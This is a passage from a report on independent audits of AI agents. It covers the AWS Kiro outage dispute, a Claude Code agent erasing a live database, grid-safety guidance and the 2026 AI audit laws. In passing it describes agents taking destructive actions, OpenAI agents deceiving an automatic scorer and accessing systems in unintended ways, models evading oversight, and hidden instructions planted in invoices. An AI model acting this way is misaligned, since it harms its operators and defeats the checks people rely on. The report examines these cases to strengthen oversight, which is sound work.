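Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but only Amazon could make that comparison. If several customers had automatic requests to Cost Explorer that failed for 13 hours, their logs would support the newspaper's figure for the length of the interruption, but the customers would not know why the service was down.

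Amazon built Kiro, deployed it and ran the systems that recorded what it did, so copies of the logs would not be enough unless an outside witness held their digital fingerprints. AWS's internal report might also explain a good deal, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the company never shared it publicly.

Another dispute at Amazon shows why an auditor should ask for every version of such a report. In March 2026, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping website in a week, managers prepared a document for a meeting. An early version listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw both versions. The deletion doesn't prove a cover-up, since the early version may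 have been wrong, but an auditor who received only the final version would not know to ask about it.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. If so, an audit of the agent's actions alone would have found nothing, because a person made the change. The auditor would also have needed a record of the agent's advice.

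Press coverage of the AWS interruption has also produced a third version of events. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, describes Kiro's changes as unauthorised and its actions as central to the interruption. But the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes. The OECD entry is labelled as AI-generated, so it adds little independent evidence.

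The cause of a smaller accident is clearer because the person responsible explained it. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when the agent erased the live site, including a database with years of course material. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the live system from duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and for letting it make changes from start to finish without the usual safety checks. By his account, the faulty setup and the agent's freedom to act both contributed to the accident. The same combination may well have caused the AWS interruption.

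### Official advice for equipment that moves

Cost Explorer only displays bills, whereas operational technology, meaning computers that run physical equipment, can open a dam's gates or change the chemicals in drinking water. On 3 December 2025, shortly before the AWS interruption, security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives advice on using AI with such equipment. The American agency CISA led the work with its Australian counterpart. The advice covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

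The agencies recommend that operators test in stages, starting on equipment meant only for tests, then moving to more realistic systems that include real hardware but don't run anything important. Operators should move to live equipment only after enough testing on those systems. For the grid company's agent, this could mean a simulated control room first, then a spare controller with a real but disconnected circuit breaker. An outside auditor could watch the second stage and choose some of the faults without risking anyone's electricity supply.

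The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, warning that problems can grow before operators notice them. Where an AI system does change the control logic, they suggest safety limits, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person must step in. The alternative readings matter because a person who sees only the AI's summary of a faulty reading will probably accept that summary. Operators should also be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control, which requires staff who still know how to use them.

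The agencies also want operators to know how many false alarms a system raises for each real fault, and they warn that false alarms can distract staff and cause further mistakes.

Several recommendations would make an audit easier. Operators should keep timestamped logs of an AI system's inputs and outputs, and give the system an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. If AWS had done this with Kiro, its logs could at least show whether the engineer or the agent issued the delete command. Cloud contracts should also set out audit capabilities. The agencies acknowledge that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce, even where the law requires one. They also acknowledge that most international technical standards for AI suit office systems better than physical equipment.

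The advice is voluntary, and the regular audits it calls for need not be independent. An operator can carry out its own security audits or obtain proof that the AI's supplier has done so. NERC's regional auditors could use the agencies' recommendations as a checklist, but they could not penalise a company just for ignoring them.

### Infrastructure and the four questions

The harm from infrastructure failures ranges from trivial to deadly. A customer who can't see a cloud bill can look again the next day, but a power cut can stop a ventilator or a water pump, and restoring electricity later won't undo the injury. Failures can also spread faster than people can respond. NERC's alert on data centres concerned changes within seconds that left little or no time to react. A supervisor can approve a software update in advance but can't approve every command during a ten-second emergency, so fixed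 limits and automatic shutdowns have to control the agent. An auditor should test these before the agent goes live, because an audit every three years would come far too late.

Physical measurements give infrastructure outside evidence that banks and clinics mostly lack. Suppose a region uses 1,000 megawatts of electricity, of which its own power stations generate 900 and a neighbouring company supplies 100. The grid company's agent logs that it cut local generation by 50 megawatts. If demand stayed the same, the neighbour must now be supplying 150. If the neighbour's meter still reads 100, either demand also fell by 50 megawatts, which customers' meters can show, or the log is wrong. To fake the event, someone would have to alter records at several organisations so that they still added up.

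These measurements show what the equipment did, but not whether an agent or a person gave the command, or whether anyone approved it. They also reveal little about changes that have had no effect yet. If an agent raises a transformer's alarm temperature, the change won't affect any meter reading until the transformer overheats. The auditor should get the neighbour's readings directly from the neighbour, as with a bank's suppliers.

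Auditors clearly have more legal access to evidence in electricity than in the cloud case. The regional organisations can demand evidence from companies without being invited, and FERC can send its own auditors. In the dispute over Kiro, the public has had to rely on what Amazon chose to publish and what its employees told a newspaper.

Few agents are publicly known to control physical equipment without a person's approval. CISA and its partners describe language models as used mainly in business networks, sometimes on data exported from the equipment, and simpler predictive models as used closer to the machinery. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that give recommendations to Texas grid operators. The Electric Power Research Institute has a tool that answers questions about grid alarms in ordinary language (EPRI, 2026). Choi's *Control Room of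 the Future* presents a national laboratory's control-room AI mainly as help for the operator, though the AI is also meant to automate repetitive tasks.

This may change soon. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026) reports on a panel in Montreal where OATI, which sells software to grid operators, California's grid operator and two research organisations discussed field experience of AI agents. There may also already be more agents than outsiders know about, because utilities have good security reasons not to publish what runs in their control rooms. NERC's regional auditors are better placed to find out, because they could ask each company for a list of its agents and what each one can switch on or off.

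## Whom the laws and certificates of 2026 subject to an audit

NERC's auditors examine the companies that run the grid, where an agent would work. The AI laws that American states passed in 2026 mostly require audits of the few companies that develop the most capable models. The European Union puts more duties on deployers but rarely requires an outsider to check whether they fulfil them.

### Illinois: yearly audits of large developers

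In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies include Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

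Under the law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to others. A bank that rents a model to pay invoices doesn't deploy it in this sense, so the audit doesn't cover the bank.

Each developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section of the law on these frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping control. An agent that repeated Knight Capital's $460 million loss would fall outside this definition, because the loss was less than half the financial threshold.

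The audit is more relevant to agents that developers run themselves, because the framework must cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. From 2028, an auditor could therefore ask OpenAI how its staff responded to alarms like those of June 2026.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified, because it injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents aimed to deceive an automatic scorer,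 but lawyers could dispute whether the scorer was a control and how much the risk had risen.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But a developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year, as factories in Gujarat could. Ghanem and Al-Bander rate auditors' independence from 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0 and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate organisation that the audited company pays gets 2, which is what the Illinois audits would get. An auditor gets 3 only if someone else appoints and pays them and they have enforceable access rights.

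The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the law. This gives the auditor more power than METR had, because the law sets the scope of the audit and OpenAI could not have limited it to seven questions. However, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict taking notes or keeping copies. Without copies, an auditor may be unable to show a second auditor how they reached a finding, which would make backchecks like Gujarat's difficult.

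Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Both can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. By contrast, the SEC's staff got the report on Knight directly from the consultant.

A bad audit report is not an offence in itself and doesn't oblige the developer to withdraw its model. But failing to follow its own framework can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the audit requirement. Bad publicity might worry a developer more, especially if its customers are banks and hospitals that have to justify their choice of supplier.

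### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits, CIO Dive reported. Neither law requires anyone to undergo an audit. One regulates auditors, and the other creates an official status for organisations that assess AI risks.

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. Such an audit examines the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The system could belong to a bank or hospital rather than a developer, so the law could apply to audits of deployers if another law or a customer required them.

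Registered auditors may not review their own work or have interests that would impair their independence, but the client may pay them a reasonable fee. Their reports must list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any serious gaps in the evidence or access they had. If an auditor of the hypothetical bank couldn't find out what the bookkeeper saw on her phone, the auditor would have to report that. The report goes to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it.

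The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving them a chance to correct or contest the violation. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically meet several of the requirements, and their own board investigates complaints about them.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, but not afterward. An auditor who hopes to work for the company later therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

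The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The organisation they assess may pay them at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

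In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed one of the standards identified under SB 813, but the audit does not settle the case. An earlier draft would have presumed that a developer with a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff could show otherwise. Dropping this presumption gives developers less reason to seek an assessment, but also less reason to look for a lenient assessor. That seems a good trade, given how factories in Gujarat chose their auditors.

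### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company will have internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator to do the same, and an independent board committee to oversee the controls and checks.

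In one respect, the accord gives the outside auditor a better question to answer than the Illinois law does, namely whether the controls are "operating as intended". This is close to what financial auditors mean by operating effectiveness. The accord also requires the controls to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a failure that matters for agents. OpenAI's controls had failed to prevent this in both June and July.

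The accord leaves almost everything else to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises part of the terms as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, although the companies will meet to develop standards. The four layers don't specify what the auditor may see or who pays. A bad result goes to the company's own board committee, which must make sure someone fixes the problem. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding".

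Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. It therefore contains no commitment from Amazon, whose coding agent Kiro was involved in the disputed cloud outage. The accord allows that its steps may later become law. A company that had already worked with an outside auditor for two years might find it harder to call such a law impractical.

### The European Union: duties without an outside check

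The EU's AI Act covers far more organisations than the American laws. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for certain listed purposes and AI in products such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between deployers and providers. A provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, so a bank that built its own agent on a rented model would be both provider and deployer.

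Four of the Act's articles matter most for an auditor:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority, to monitor the system and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires.
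- **Article 43** determines who checks a system before it goes on the market or into use.

Neither Article 12 nor Article 26 requires an outside witness for the logs or any other means of detecting changes to them. A deployer could therefore comply with an ordinary log, which would get grade 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for evidence. Under the six-month minimum, a deployer could also delete the records of a March problem before an auditor arrived in October, unless another law required keeping them longer.

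Under Article 43, providers check their own systems for most listed uses. Outside certifiers, which the Act calls notified bodies, are involved in assessing some biometric systems. Products such as medical devices follow their own sector's procedures, which often involve a notified body. A provider that substantially modifies a system must repeat the assessment.

This produces odd results for the agents discussed so far. The hypothetical bank's payment agent would probably not count as high-risk, because paying invoices is not on the Act's list. An agent that judges whether a plumber can afford a loan or serves as a safety component in the electricity supply would be on the list, but its provider could assess it without an outsider. A system like Doctronic's would probably count as a medical device and need an outside certificate, but the certifier would examine the product, not whether a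 particular clinic's doctors were really reviewing its decisions.

Even when providers assess themselves, national authorities can demand logs and documents, order a provider to withdraw a system, and fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking these duties. These sanctions are much stronger than those in Illinois, but an authority first has to suspect a problem. The Act's preamble describes the limited use of outside certifiers as suitable for "an initial phase" because of their current level of experience. That is a fair reason for a temporary rule if certifiers are being trained in the meantime.

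Ghanem and Al-Bander use a theoretical model to estimate how much an internal audit of an AI agent would miss. In the model, a company's own audit team works with a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. The team finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses have causes it shares with the first agent and that the team reports what it finds 60% of the time. But in half of the fault classes, the team finds nothing whatever values are assumed for these two percentages.

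The high-risk duties will also take effect later than planned. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What this leaves for deployers

| Instrument | Who must have an outside check | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | What follows a bad result |
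|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | A redacted public report; fines if the developer broke its own framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Whoever wants the audit | Whatever the client agrees to, with serious gaps listed in the report | A report to the client, with no duty to publish it |
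| White House accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | No rule | No rule | The company's board committee oversees repairs |
| EU AI Act | Providers of some biometric systems and many regulated products | The provider | The provider's documents and, where needed, the system itself | No certificate, so the provider can't lawfully sell the system |

None of these laws and certificates requires an outsider to check whether a bank's approval step or a hospital's review has been working. EU law comes closest because it makes deployers legally responsible for oversight and logs, but it leaves them to check their own performance unless an authority intervenes. Outside checks on deployers come mainly from sector regulators such as NERC and the OCC.

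It makes sense to start with developers because one model may run inside thousands of banks, clinics and utilities, so a single audit of its developer could find a flaw that affects all of them. Large developers are also few enough for a small auditing profession to cover. But the Illinois audit concerns catastrophic risks, so the hypothetical bank could read a clean report and still not know how often the model follows instructions hidden in an invoice.

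### How deep should an audit of a developer go?

Two developers could both pass an "independent audit" after very different amounts of scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees, how long the audit lasts and how well it guards against deception by the company.

The first level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. It roughly matches the best current practice, and the auditor still depends heavily on what the company provides. At the second level, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the organisation as a whole. The third and fourth levels move towards continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

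Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They don't recommend the top two levels yet, because auditors still lack some of the necessary methods. METR's investigators ran into this problem at OpenAI, where they could not rule out subtle changes to the records.

Illinois doesn't specify a level. Its requirements for internal controls and access to unredacted documents resemble those of the second level, but a company and its auditor could interpret "reasonably necessary" narrowly, which would bring the audit closer to the first. A short audit of one system might be enough for an agent that orders a bank's stationery, although Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for developers. For an agent that makes large payments, the bank's supervisor would also want protection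 against deception. A witnessed log and records from payees' banks would provide some of that protection at far lower cost than continuous surveillance of a developer.

### Certificates that a deployer can buy

A deployer that wants to reassure customers can already seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 without waiting for a law. This international standard for managing AI within an organisation covers matters such as policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

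ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to be impartial and have staff competent in AI. It builds on general rules for certifiers, which forbid them to certify a management system they helped design. The client chooses and pays the certifier, which normally returns every year and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the standard covers who controls the auditor, but not whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the client's or whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

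Such a certificate would be reasonable evidence that the bank has someone responsible for its payment agent and a process for reviewing the agent's risks. It would be weak evidence that a particular control worked, because the bookkeeper could approve ninety payments a day without reading them even if the bank had an excellent management system.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate for the agent itself. The first step is to define the agent's limits, including its permitted actions, its subject area, the rules it must follow and how much it may do without approval. Software then generates test cases from an "ontology", a structured description of an industry's concepts and regulations. For each regulation, it generates at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should refuse to break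 it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, for example, so the software also generates cases just above and below that amount. Other cases contain hidden instructions meant to trick the agent.

The result is a "Trust Certificate" that software can verify and that applies to one version of the agent. Its verdict is approved, conditional or rejected. Agents with more freedom to act have to pass more tests and score higher.

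In a pilot study, Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 test cases for financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare, using American and Vietnamese rules. They compared the ontology method with three simpler ones:

- giving an AI model only the agent's role and industry
- adding a set of imagined users, or "personas", and categories of situation
- adding loose passages of text from the ontology

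The study judged the cases against 125 requirements from original regulations and 25 planted faults. It withheld 30% of the ontology from the ontology method to keep the method from simply repeating the answers.

The ontology method's tests covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, against 33.1% for the persona method, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The pattern held with two other AI models. However, the ontology method was not clearly better than the other two methods once Tuan and Sanyal corrected for the number of comparisons. A bank might therefore get almost as much from asking a good model for test cases as from building a detailed description of its industry.

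The coverage figure also describes the tests, not the safety of any agent. Even the best method left more than half of the requirements untested, so an agent judged "approved" could still fail many of them. An AI model judged whether each case tested a given requirement, and Tuan and Sanyal have not yet compared its judgements with those of human experts.

They also report a case from a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers in a trial alongside the normal process. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, and the simulated tests flagged the cause, a setting that removed the accents from Vietnamese names. This is a single example from the people who built the method, but it suggests that tests before launch can find ordinary configuration mistakes. The bank, not the agent's supplier, would have been legally responsible for such a miss.

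A Trust Certificate would show that a specific version of an agent passed specific tests in a simulation. An auditor of a live deployment would still have to establish that the bank was running that version with the same permissions and settings, which attestation could help with. The certificate would not cover what happened after launch, such as the software update that hid the account number. Tuan and Sanyal accept this limit and present their method as a complement to controls on agents in use.

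### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running the auditor register proposed in an earlier version of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the whole cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but the fee would keep out many small specialists.

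The law caps total fees at the scheme's reasonable cost but doesn't require them to cover all of it, so the state could subsidise small firms. Both states have also tried to avoid making companies pay for the same work twice. Illinois will accept compliance with a designated federal standard if it requires equivalent audits, and California's agency must, where practicable, let organisations reuse suitable assessments. Cost is a weak objection to auditing the developers covered by SB 315, which have revenue above $500 million, but a much stronger one for a rural clinic that uses one AI agent for scheduling.

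Companies also worry that auditors could leak their secrets. Illinois therefore allows redactions and strict rules for reading documents on site, and it lets developers prevent auditors from keeping any materials. That last rule makes it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later. California's AB 1405 makes this easier by requiring auditors to keep the documents that support their findings for ten years. As a compromise, the developer could keep the documents while an outside witness holds their cryptographic hashes, so that a second auditor could confirm years later that the documents had not changed.

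The shortage of auditors is harder to solve by drafting a better law. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" auditing standards, but Adan and colleagues found that AI auditors lack shared standards. The start dates of 2028 and 2029 give the profession some time to develop them. California's treatment of accountants brings in people who already know how to test controls, though they would still need to learn how agents fail.

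AI auditors could do some of the work, but adding more of them helps less than one might expect. If they share a model, they will tend to miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling to calculate how many independent opinions a group of similar auditors is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of auditors and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Ten AI auditors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent auditors. A hundred would be equivalent to slightly less than two. A bank short of auditors would therefore gain more from one person with a simple matching program than from ninety more copies of the same AI auditor.
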